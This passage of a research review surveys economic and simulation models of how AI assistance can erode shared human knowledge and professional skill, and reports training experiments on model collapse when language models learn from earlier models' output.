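| AI precision | Specific part right | Long-run stock | General part right | Both right | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 7.9 | over 99% | 68% | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 5.9 | 98% | 73% | 0.001 |
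| 0.50 | 78% | 3.9 | 95% | 74% | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 81% | 1.9 | 84% | 68% | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 83% | 1.1 | 70% | 58% | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 83% | 0 | 0% | 0% | none: every stock collapses |

Up to an AI precision of about 0.88, the stock of knowledge can stay at zero, at the high level in the third column, or at a tipping point between them, from which any disturbance moves it away. As precision rises, the high level and the tipping point approach each other until they meet at a stock of roughly 0.6. Above a precision of about 0.88, zero is the only steady state, so a very small improvement in the AI can cause a stock of 0.6 to eventually fall to zero.

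The "both right" column shows why welfare rises and then falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. Moderately accurate advice is much better than a guess and reduces general knowledge only slightly. Once the advice is good, further accuracy helps less, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak if people know enough about their own case to begin with. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

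The first people to use the AI benefit from it even when their successors do not. At a precision of 0.90, people who inherit the knowledge stock of 7.9 get both parts right 83% of the time, far more often than without AI. A fishing fleet that arrives at an untouched fish stock has the same advantage.

A lower elasticity removes the tipping point, but very accurate AI still does harm. With an elasticity of 2 in the same example, advice that brings specific accuracy to 92% raises the share of fully right decisions to 83%, but advice that brings it to 97% lowers the share to 53%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare tends to zero as accuracy grows without limit, whatever the elasticity.

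This qualifies the Stone Center's claim that in professions with mandatory training AI "erodes but doesn't eliminate" collective knowledge. The claim is true at any given accuracy, but if mandatory training only makes effort less elastic, the stock of knowledge can still become very small. A rule guaranteeing a minimum amount of learning would protect it better. In the example, a guaranteed contribution of 1 would keep the stock at 2.70 or above however accurate the AI became.

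### Critical depensation in a knowledge stock

The trap in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has the same form as critical depensation in a fishery, although they do not make this comparison. Below the tipping point, people learn too little to maintain what they know, just as sparse abalone fertilise too few eggs to sustain their population.

Switching off the AI is the equivalent of a fishing ban. At an AI precision of 0.75, a knowledge stock of 0.05 eventually collapses if people keep using the AI. If they stop, the tipping point falls to 0.0001 and the stock recovers. Switching off the AI would come too late only if the community had lost almost all its knowledge and got the general part right less than 1% of the time. That threshold would be higher with other parameters, but a community that has passed the tipping point for continued AI use can still recover if it stops using the AI. The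 paper's proposed remedy, a temporary ban followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy, relies on this.

Other models of human ability also have tipping points. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a capability $z$, between 0 and 1, that people renew by exploring problems themselves. If exploration accounts for a share $s$ of their activity, capability can hold steady above zero only where

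$$z^{\gamma-1}(1-z)=\frac{\rho(1-s)}{\eta s}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the rate of renewal, $\rho$ is the rate of decay, and $\gamma$ measures how much existing capability helps people gain more. If $\gamma=2$, the left side cannot exceed a quarter. When the decay rate is a tenth of the renewal rate, capability collapses once exploration drops below about 29%.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a similar drop in a simulation. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90. The paper takes its name from an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations. Where the drop occurs depends on chosen settings, including an assumption that AI can do about 70% of professional cognitive tasks, so the simulation does not estimate where a real threshold lies.

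### How sharply people cut their effort

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured the elasticity behind the trap. They also argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that licences, liability and professional pride keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning, so the elasticity must differ between fields. One field could therefore be close to collapse while another is safe. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, since they mention that medical training requirements make effort less elastic.

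Measuring the elasticity is harder than the critique suggests, because the two papers define it differently. Kallel and El Louadi use effort elasticity, the percentage by which people cut their effort when AI accuracy rises by 1%. The cutoff of 4 applies to reward elasticity. In the worked example, a person whose reward elasticity is always 4 has an effort elasticity of about 0.9 when AI precision is 0.25 and about 3 when precision is 1. So a field experiment that found an effort elasticity of 3 would not show that reward elasticity was below 4.

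Kallel and El Louadi propose studying teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and counting what their members add to shared repositories and documentation. They would count people who contribute less separately from people who stop contributing, because they expect the second group to matter more for collapse. They concede that the design would measure the response to adopting AI, which is not the parameter in the model, and that people may adjust differently over decades than over months. A move to private channels could also look like a loss of learning in these counts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the decline of Stack Overflow in support, but it too could reflect a move to private channels.

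### Better pooling and partly separate learning

The model's most secure result is that better pooling of human knowledge raises welfare at every elasticity. When more people share what they learn, each person inherits a larger stock of knowledge, which makes learning more worthwhile. But the protection against collapse grows slowly. In the example, ten times as many people pooling their knowledge would raise the collapse threshold from a precision of 0.88 to 1.51.

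A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), considers the possibility that AI does some of the pooling. In one extension of the main model, Acemoglu and colleagues let the scale of pooling grow exponentially with AI accuracy. Effort falls at least exponentially as accuracy rises, so general knowledge still tends to zero if the growth rate of pooling is below half the reward elasticity.

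With an elasticity of 5, the AI could avoid this result only by multiplying the scale of pooling by more than 12 for every extra unit of precision. No AI could do that forever, because the number of people whose knowledge it can pool is limited. It might do so for a while, though, and the proof concerns what happens as accuracy grows without limit.

Another extension loosens the link between specific and general learning by having effort $h$ contribute $h^\beta$ to the general stock. A trap then appears only if the reward elasticity exceeds $4/\beta$. This cutoff is 8 when $\beta=1/2$, where halving effort reduces a person's public contribution by only 29%, and 2 when $\beta=2$. The stock is safe from any AI only if $\beta=0$, when the public contribution does not depend on effort.

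The paper's introduction describes this extension as letting people choose the direction of their learning, but $\beta$ is fixed in the proofs. People in the model therefore can't respond to AI by leaving the specific part to it and working on general questions. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people did this systematically, the central mechanism would fail. Learners in the model would have no reason to do it because general contributions earn them nothing, but scientists who build their reputations on published discoveries do have a reason.

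### If the AI also gets worse

A decline in the quality of AI advice does not follow from the model's equations, though Kallel and El Louadi call it the model's most distinctive prediction. AI accuracy is fixed in the model. Advice about specific cases stays just as precise after all general knowledge is gone, and becomes useless only because nobody can apply it.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model an AI that gets worse with use. People work in pairs on a joint product, and each can do their share themselves, leave it to an AI or do nothing. Model collapse reduces the value of the AI's work in proportion to the number of people using it.

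With the parameters in one of the paper's illustrations, a person's own work costs them 2 and adds 2.25 to both their own payoff and their partner's. AI work costs 1.5 and at first adds just as much. If everyone does their own work, each person earns 2.5. AI use then spreads to half the population. By then, AI work adds only 1.75, so it is no better for the user than working unaided. People who still work unaided gain as much from their own work as before, but half of their possible partners now contribute less. Their payoff falls to 2.25, and AI users earn the same.

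The argument holds whenever some people keep working without AI in the long run, and Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls in that case. They find that welfare rises for tasks that nobody would do without AI. Both results assume that heavy use degrades the AI, which training experiments would have to test.

### New knowledge from AI and from older experts

In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most vulnerable to evidence. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI systems have also proved new theorems in mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi propose adding a contribution from AI that grows with its accuracy. If that contribution grows fast enough, the stock of general knowledge rises as AI improves.

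Acemoglu and colleagues have an extension on this point, which the critique does not discuss. They add a constant inflow of synthetic data, such as the results of an AI that tests its ideas against a proof checker. The stock of knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, even if nobody learns. They prove that the lowest and highest steady states still decline as AI accuracy rises. However, the proof holds the inflow constant while the AI improves, so it does not address the objection that a better AI would discover more.

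The proof also covers only the stock and people's effort, not welfare, and a small inflow can make a large difference to welfare. Before AI, people in the worked example contributed about 29 in each period. If AI discoveries contributed 1, about 3% of that, this alone would hold the stock at 2.70, where people get the general part right 90% of the time. With nearly perfect specific advice, they would get both parts right almost as often, compared with 68% without AI. With an inflow of 0.1, they would get both right 67% of the time, about the same as without AI. Whether very accurate AI does harm in the long run therefore depends on the size of this inflow, which neither paper estimates.

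In the model, everyone gets the community's existing general knowledge without having to study, but much of real study consists of learning what others already know. If effort also improved a person's own general knowledge, people would have a strong reason to study when the shared stock was very low, because the first pieces of general knowledge are the most valuable. They would study even at a stock of zero, so the stock could not stay there, though it might still settle at a low level.

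Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every learner in the model is alike and makes a single choice about effort, with no older generation whose main work is to maintain and pass on what it knows. The grandmother comparison comes from evolutionary anthropology, where some researchers explain long human lives by the help that women past childbearing give to their descendants. A senior doctor writes guidelines and corrects trainees for reasons other than getting advice about a patient, so AI advice does not remove her reason to continue.

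Robbins notes that such experts would have the same mathematical effect as the synthetic data, since their contribution would keep the stock above zero. The existing proof would then apply to them too, including the result that the stock declines as AI improves. But treating experts as a constant inflow is too optimistic, because every expert starts as a beginner. If AI removes the reason for people to learn at 25, fewer of them will be experts at 60. An older generation can maintain general knowledge for several decades, but after that the inflow shrinks unless something else has kept beginners learning.

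## Models of skill loss inside firms and professions

Most beginners learn a profession by working for an employer. A junior lawyer drafts clauses for a partner and learns from the partner's corrections. Employers therefore do much to renew a profession's skill, but they often don't gain from it.

### Who pays for training

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker explained why firms have no incentive to pay for training in skills that are equally useful at other firms. Rivals will offer a trained worker a wage that matches her new productivity, and her own firm must pay the same or lose her, so it cannot recover the cost of training. Becker concluded that trainees would pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) start from this result and note an exception that Acemoglu and Pischke found in 1999. Where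 pay scales are compressed, so that training raises productivity more than wages, a firm can keep part of the gain.

AI can make firms unwilling to train juniors even when the training is worth more than it costs. Suppose a year of supervision costs a firm 60 in senior staff time, and the junior does routine work worth 80. The firm can pay her 20 and break even, and she gains skill worth 100 in later earnings. Now suppose an AI tool can do the same routine work for 30, so her work is worth only 30. Training her is still worthwhile, since 60 of supervision produces 30 of work and 100 of skill. But the firm would break even only if she paid it 30, and she may have no savings. Banks are reluctant to lend against skill because they cannot repossess it.

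Skilled people are more like fish than web pages, because a lawyer who works for one firm is not available to another. A firm that hires trained people but trains nobody relies on others to maintain the supply. Unlike a fishing boat, however, the firm has to pay for what it takes, and a shortage raises wages. The supply is therefore depleted only if beginners cannot respond to those higher wages, for instance because they cannot afford to train.

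Nolan Lovett applied this reasoning to whole professions in a July 2026 paper that shares its title, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, with Kallel and El Louadi's critique. Lovett argues that firms' individually sensible decisions to adopt AI can deplete the expertise that a profession needs to renew itself. Checking AI output depends on the same expertise, a link Lovett calls the "Validation Tether". PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, gives the example of advertising agencies that save money on entry-level work and may later lack senior staff who can catch the AI's mistakes. Lovett's paper is conceptual and contains no new data.

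### Fewer juniors beside the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows how automation could slow growth even if every novice keeps a job. The model is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and have to learn beside someone who has it. Everyone in the model spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Each novice works for a single expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

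Each expert has $N$ units of routine work. Machines do $I$ of them, so the expert hires $N-I$ novices for the rest. Because $N-I$ is above one, the economy needs only some of its experts. The least skilled experts find no novices to hire, while the best each pass their skill on to several. Output therefore grows by a factor of $(N-I)^{\theta}$ each period, where $\theta$ is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

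Suppose machines take over a further $\Delta$ units of routine work and are $m/h$ times as productive at it as novices. After $n$ periods, output relative to what it would have been without the change is

$$\left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\Delta}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{N-I}\right)^{\theta n-(1-\theta)}.$$

In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, $\theta$ is 0.5, and each expert now hires 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. Output immediately rises by 68%, but its growth drops from 30% a period to under 10%. The gain disappears after three periods, and after five periods output is 30% lower than it would have been. The discount rate implies periods of about ten years, so the reversal takes roughly three decades.

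The novices whom the best experts no longer hire work for less skilled experts instead, so they learn less and later have less to teach. They would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no wealth and wages cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore ignore part of the future income that training these novices would have created.

Whether the early gain outweighs the later loss depends heavily on how much people value the future. Leaving out the cost of machines, Ide's welfare formula gives a loss of about 17% in this example if people discount the future by 4% a year, and a gain of 7% if they discount it by 5%. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. Growth could rise if automation saved the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices. Payroll data suggest that firms exposed to AI hire fewer juniors, but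 the data do not record whom those juniors now learn from.

### Why a well-informed manager may still choose skill loss

In Ide's model, automation affects whom people learn from. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, look at a single worker who loses practice. A decision-maker chooses the share $u$ of the work that goes to AI. With skill $S$, the worker produces

$$y=(1-u)S+(\alpha+\beta S-\gamma u)u.$$

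Here $\alpha$ is the part of AI's contribution that every user gets, $\beta$ measures how much more a skilled user gets from AI, and $\gamma$ makes each further use less valuable. Skill moves towards $\bar S(1-u)$ at rate $\kappa$, where $\bar S$ is the worker's potential, so heavier AI use lowers skill in the long run.

In one of their examples, $\bar S=1$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=1.3$ and $\kappa=0.3$ a year. A worker who plans ten years ahead would choose 14% AI use, while a manager who expects to stay three years would choose 26%. The manager's choice leaves the worker with about 14% less skill than her own choice would.

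The equations also show why the manager is content. With $\gamma=1$, which reproduces both usage levels, and use held at 26% from the start, output jumps by 22%, returns to its old level after about five years and ends up 6% lower, after the manager has left. The worker's own choice would also eventually reduce her output, by about 1%, but she accepts this because the gains come first. Telling either of them about deskilling would not change their choices, because the model assumes that they already know about it.

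Caosun and Aral call the outcome an augmentation trap only if the worker is worse off over her whole career than she would have been without AI. In this example, the manager's choice leaves her slightly better off if her pay equals her output and she discounts the future by 10% a year. But this gain disappears if each unit of skill is worth an extra 0.05 to her outside the job, for example because it helps her find another employer.

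In the model, a workforce can split in two if AI is about as useful to a novice as to an expert. Less skilled workers rely on AI more, lose skill and then rely on it still more, while experienced workers use it little and keep improving. In one example, skill ranges from 0 to 5 and workers who start below about 1.67 end up with none. That threshold assumes the decision-maker puts no value on future skill, so a more patient employer might avoid the split. The model also assumes that workers learn nothing from using AI, which rules out tutoring and any new skills gained from supervising it.

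*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and calibrates it partly to productivity experiments. The AI gradually takes over tasks that once required senior judgment, and juniors can become senior only by practising on the tasks it does not cover. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior people. The loss reaches 1.5% of the firm's tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on how fast AI absorbs tacit knowledge, which Catrinescu acknowledges nobody has measured.

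### Reliable AI and the human fallback

Employers also need skilled people for when the AI fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more reliable a system is, the less able its operators are to take over when it breaks down. Singh and colleagues build this into a two-period model. They separate an AI's capability (the quality of its work when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). The firm decides how much work to give to people even though the AI would do it better.

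In an invented example, an AI handles 1,000 jobs a year and fails on 50. Dealing with those failures keeps a worker in practice, and the worker fixes 90% of them, so five jobs go wrong. If the AI improves and fails on only five, the worker gets out of practice and fixes only two, so three jobs go wrong, which is still fewer than before. The lost skill would matter much more during an outage, when the worker would have to do every job alone.

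As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to maintain workers' skills, and workers have fewer chances to practise. Workers in the model also learn from the gap between their own work and the AI's. They learn little from an AI that rarely works, and if it never fails, they have no failures to prepare for. The firm may therefore involve workers most when the AI's reliability is intermediate.

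A firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When workers can move and employers offer similar pay, firms compete by offering jobs that build skill. This can shift practice towards people who are already fairly skilled, because extra skill is worth more to them in the labour market. Competition may therefore preserve skill among mid-level workers while leaving beginners with less practice. Mobility reduces firms' total investment in skill if workers give little weight to what a job teaches, but not necessarily if they give it a lot.

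### How temporary cheap AI can leave lasting reliance

The models so far have an employer or an expert who plans ahead. In Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, people imitate each other instead. Someone who works alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice. Someone who uses AI earns a fixed benefit $b$, and their skill falls towards 0. From time to time each person looks at a random peer who works the other way and copies them with probability

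$$\tfrac12+0.4\times(\text{peer's earnings}-\text{own earnings}).$$

A population of experts adopts AI only if $b$ is above 1, since experts already earn 1 working alone. Once they all use AI, they don't go back as soon as $b$ falls below 1, because they have lost their skill. The first person to go back earns almost nothing, attracts few imitators and may give up before relearning much. With Lambiotte's main parameters, the population returns to working alone only if $b$ is below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, universal AI use and no AI use are both stable.

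Lambiotte then lets people occasionally choose at random, which narrows this range to between 0.48 and 0.82. The simulated population starts with few AI users and a benefit of $b=0.6$. The benefit doubles to 1.2 for a while, as it might when prices are low, and then returns to 0.6. If people reconsider about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adjust, and the results are as follows.

| Length of the cheap period | Runs in which most people still use AI long afterwards |
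|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 0% |
| 16 weeks | 30% |
| 17 weeks | 100% |

A person who has used AI for 16 weeks keeps 4% of their original skill. At $b=0.6$, they earn far more with AI than without it, although they earned 1 working alone before the cheap period.

The result depends on people not looking ahead. If that person stopped using AI, they would earn less for about four weeks, then more, and would have recovered the whole loss after ten or eleven weeks. Anyone who could foresee this and afford the temporary drop in earnings would stop using AI. So the model best fits workers under constant pressure to deliver, or managers whose firms judge them on the current quarter.

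Doubling the speed of relearning makes a return easier by raising the threshold for it from 0.32 to 0.49. Slower skill loss leaves that threshold unchanged and only lengthens the time AI must stay cheap to cause lasting reliance. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, skill would grow back if people stopped using AI, but restoring the old price does not make them stop.

### The threshold near 0.85

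*The enrichment paradox* is the closest of these models to the fishery. If $H$ is human capability and $D$ the share of work that people delegate to AI, then

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(1-D)(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)-\beta DH.$$

This is the earlier equation for renewal and decay, except for the small constant $\varepsilon$, which represents relearning from scratch. Delegation lowers renewal and raises decay. People also delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so a decline in their capability leads to more delegation and further decline.

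The simulated drop in human capability described earlier is steepest near an AI capability of 0.85. This threshold depends on chosen parameters, of which only the rates of learning and forgetting are informed by data, and it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 as the parameters vary. The paper calls it a "model-derived hypothesis". Without the random variation in the simulations, full human capability would remain stable for any AI capability below 1. The paper nevertheless compares the threshold with benchmark scores and places GPT-4 just past it in March 2023, which puts far too much weight on a simulated number.

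Its claim of near-irreversible loss is also too strong. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the paper puts the recovery time at around $100/\alpha$. But if everybody stopped delegating, capability in its equation would rise from zero to half its maximum in about $4.6/\alpha$, because recovery speeds up once it has begun.

### Predictions that could be tested

Caosun and Aral suggest using AI outages as a natural test of skill loss, comparing heavy users' unaided performance during outages with their own earlier work and with that of colleagues who rely on AI less. A drop would be evidence of deskilling, though researchers would have to separate lost skill from the disruption of losing a familiar tool. To test the role of short-term incentives, a firm could randomly assign some managers to yearly bonuses and others to bonuses based on several years' results. The model predicts heavier AI use and more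 skill loss under the yearly bonuses, but only where AI use is close to the level at which it reduces long-run output.

The models disagree most about recovery. Caosun and Aral's example implies that workers regain half their lost skill in 2.3 years once they resume unaided work. *The enrichment paradox* predicts very slow recovery after deep losses, even without AI. Lambiotte's model predicts that people can relearn but won't choose to after a long enough period of cheap AI. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring skill after an employer withdraws a tool, and AI use after a temporary discount ends. Lambiotte's model also predicts that two groups with the same AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, one reliant on AI and the other not. A group is more likely to return to unaided work if its skill belongs mainly to people who still work without AI.

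Researchers could not detect Ide's mechanism by counting junior jobs. They would need records from before and after a firm automated its routine work. Those records would have to link each junior to the senior people they worked with and follow the juniors until they train others.

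## Training experiments on model-written text

Baumann and colleagues' result, that AI can leave everyone worse off, assumes that heavy use degrades the AI itself. This could happen if AI fills the web with text that developers collect as training data. Researchers imitate this process on a small scale. They train a language model, use it to write a new corpus, train the next model on that corpus, and repeat for about ten generations.

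### How rare content disappears

Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs in a corpus, then writes a new corpus of the same length by drawing words at random with those frequencies. The next model learns from that new corpus and repeats the process. A word that occurred once in the first corpus will occur once in the second on average, but it has a 37% chance of not occurring at all, in which case no later model can produce it. If it does occur, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. After 12 generations, the chance of having disappeared is 86% for a word that started with one occurrence, 23% for a word that started with ten, and close to zero for a word that started with a hundred.

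*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identifies this sampling loss as the main cause of model collapse. Errors also build up if a model is too simple to represent its data or the training method has biases. Models lose rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse their output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

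Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned this pretrained model, meaning they trained it further, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They measured quality by perplexity on human text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the next token about as well as a guess among 20 equally likely ones.

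Without any of the original data, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had differently coloured tails. When Shumailov and colleagues put a random 10% of the original data into each new training set, performance fell only slightly.

The experiment's prompts always came from the original articles, so some human text influenced every generation, which probably slowed the decline. But the models wrote by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and removes unusual content faster than random sampling does.

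### Keeping the old data

Training a new model doesn't remove existing text from the web, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with each model generation's output with adding that output to the existing data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose in every configuration when the output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

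A simple linear model explains why accumulating data limits error better than replacing it. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times the first model's. If data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ of that amount. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's. The larger training set explains only part of this reduction. If each generation trains on a growing set that contains only its predecessor's output, the error after 100 generations is 5.2 times the first model's and still rising.

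TinyStories is an easy test of whether models retain rare content. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories at a kindergarten level, so even the "real" data were synthetic and had few rare words to lose. The same paper's experiment with photographs of faces was less reassuring, because error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation also requires more computing power with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added a third procedure, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. The original data make up a shrinking share of each sample, about a tenth by the tenth generation if every generation adds an equal amount. Error rose more than with full accumulation and less than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

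In another experiment, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 model on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding a small number of synthetic examples improved the model. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always made it worse, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the human data. Keeping human data may prevent a runaway decline, but synthetic data can still make a model worse.

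### What counts as collapse

Much of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers mean any increase in error compared with training on human data, some mean error that grows without limit, and others mean the loss of rare content. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

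Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error in frontier models will not rise catastrophically, because developers keep their old data and improve its quality. They expect models to lose some rare content but cannot say how much or how quickly. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on all three papers that defend accumulation, so the papers are not independent assessments.

They also calculate that at web scale developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, the state in which a model produces only one output. But rare content can disappear much sooner. In the word-drawing example, a word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, whether the corpus has a million words or a trillion.

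Other researchers are more pessimistic about the same evidence. Xing, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy*, object that an error that has stopped growing may already be unacceptable. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

That proof and Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose someone estimates an average from measurements that vary by about 1, and 0.1% of the measurements come from a faulty instrument that reads 1 too high. The estimate will be 0.001 too high on average, however many measurements there are. With 10,000 measurements, random error is about 0.01, too large for the bias to be noticeable. Beyond a million, further measurements barely help, although the estimate is still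 excellent. A small amount of bad data can therefore limit progress without causing a collapse in any ordinary sense.

### Lineages trained on Darwin

The most detailed recent experiments are in Le (2026), *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* Most of them use a word trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it and is simple enough that Le could identify exactly which words it had lost. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on a mixture of its predecessor's output and fresh sentences from the book. The results after 12 generations are below, where rare words are those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

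| Training data | Rare words present, relative to the start | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Perplexity, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh text | 0.20 | none | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| All past data kept | 1.00 | not reported | 1.3 |

Even when only 10% of the text was fresh, the loss of rare words stopped with about half of the original ones left. Keeping all past data gives a figure of 1.00 by design, because the original corpus and all its rare words stay in the training set. Perplexity still rose by 30% in that case, because model-written text diluted the original. With *Moby-Dick* in place of Darwin, perplexity rose to 1.4 times its original level when all data was kept, which was worse than the 1.2 times for a corpus that was half fresh. Some of the eight definitions of collapse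 would cover this result and others would not.

Le predicted the loss of rare words without training a model, by drawing words at random according to their frequencies in the previous corpus, as in the example at the start of this section. The predictions were off by at most 0.028 across both books and all the fresh-text mixtures. Biologists use the same calculation for the chance loss of rare genes in a small population, where migrants can bring genes back just as fresh text can bring back words.

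Le also repeated Shumailov and colleagues' experiment with OPT-125m, but without human prompts and with random sampling instead of beam search. Over ten generations without fresh text, perplexity rose from 47 to 102. With 10% fresh text it levelled off at 68, and with 30% at 56.

The model trained only on its own output kept 59% of its rare words, while random drawing would have left 33%. This is probably because each generation started again from Meta's original pretrained model, which had learned many of those words from human text. In a later test on research abstracts, Le instead had each generation continue from its predecessor's parameters, and the models became clearly worse at predicting rare words.

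### Imperfect and outdated copies

Copying loses knowledge in two ways. An imperfect copy leaves out or garbles something that is still true, like the rare words in the Darwin experiment. An outdated copy faithfully repeats something that has stopped being true. Le puts both into one equation. Let $q_t$ be the share of facts that generation $t$ has right, $\phi$ the share that fresh data supply by themselves, $\sigma$ the chance that copying passes a fact on intact, and $u$ the chance that a fact changes before the next generation. Then

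$$q_{t+1}=\phi+(1-\phi)\,\sigma(1-u)\,q_t,$$

which settles at

$$q^*=\frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma(1-u)}.$$

This example assumes a copying fidelity of 0.9 and a change rate of 0.05. If fresh data supply 0.4 of the facts, copying contributes a factor of $0.6\times0.9\times0.95=0.513$, and the models' knowledge settles at $0.4/0.487$, or about 0.82. If fresh data supply only 0.1, it settles at $0.1/0.2305$, or about 0.43. Cutting the fresh supply by three quarters therefore nearly halves the models' knowledge.

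If facts never changed, the two figures would be 0.87 and 0.53. Le's companion equation for outdated answers accounts for the whole difference in both cases, about 5% of facts in the first and 9% in the second. So imperfect copying loses some facts, and some of the answers that remain are wrong because the facts have changed.

$\phi$ corresponds to renewal in the fishery, and imperfect copying and change correspond to decay. The equation has no critical depensation, so knowledge declines smoothly as the fresh supply shrinks and recovers from any level if the supply returns.

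Old archives protect against imperfect copying, but they do not supply newer facts. A developer that keeps every page from 2015 will not lose the rare words in them, but those pages do not contain the name of whoever runs a company in 2026. The accumulation experiments could not show this problem because the stories and photographs they used had no facts that went out of date.

Le tested whether models trained on earlier models' text repeat outdated facts, using 2,000 invented people who each lived in one of 50 cities. Between model generations, each person had a fixed chance of moving to another city. Le trained OPT-125m on text about where they lived, 30% of it current and 70% written by the previous model. When nobody moved, the later models named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained only on current text. When each person had a 40% chance of moving, they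 named the right city for 12% and a former city for 8%.

Each generation of these models started again from Meta's pretrained model. When each generation instead continued from its predecessor's parameters, the model answered correctly for 65% of people who never moved, because training added new information to what the model had already learned. But when people had a 40% chance of moving, it answered correctly for only 28% and gave outdated answers for 21%.

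Le estimated $\phi$ and $\sigma$ from the runs in which nobody moved and used them to predict accuracy in the other runs. For people whom the text mentioned moderately often, the predictions were off by about 0.02 on average. The equation did not work for the most frequently mentioned people, because accuracy on facts about them barely declined and Le could not estimate $\phi$ and $\sigma$ separately. It also described models with inherited parameters poorly.

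Changing the subject of the text harmed the models much less than changing the facts did. When Le replaced the research abstracts with a newer set in each generation, the models' performance barely fell, since a new abstract rarely makes an old one false.

### Who supplies the fresh data

In the training experiments, researchers choose how much fresh text is available. In practice people have to write it, and they may ask a model instead of finding something out themselves. Le models this choice with Rogers' paradox, an idea from anthropology. In 1988 Alan Rogers showed that copying other people spreads because it is easier than learning for oneself, but only until it leaves the population no better off than if everyone had learned for themselves.

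In Le's version, a right answer is worth 1. Finding it out costs $c$ and always succeeds, so it earns $1-c$. Asking the model is free and earns $a$, the model's accuracy. If $a$ is above $1-c$, more people ask. They write down what the model told them, so the next model's training data contain fewer fresh facts and its accuracy falls. If $a$ is below $1-c$, more people find out for themselves and accuracy rises. The process stops at

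$$a^*=1-c.$$

If finding out the answer costs 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate, and people earn 0.7 whether they ask the model or find out for themselves. This is the same as they would have earned without the model, although they earn more at first, while most of the text is still fresh.

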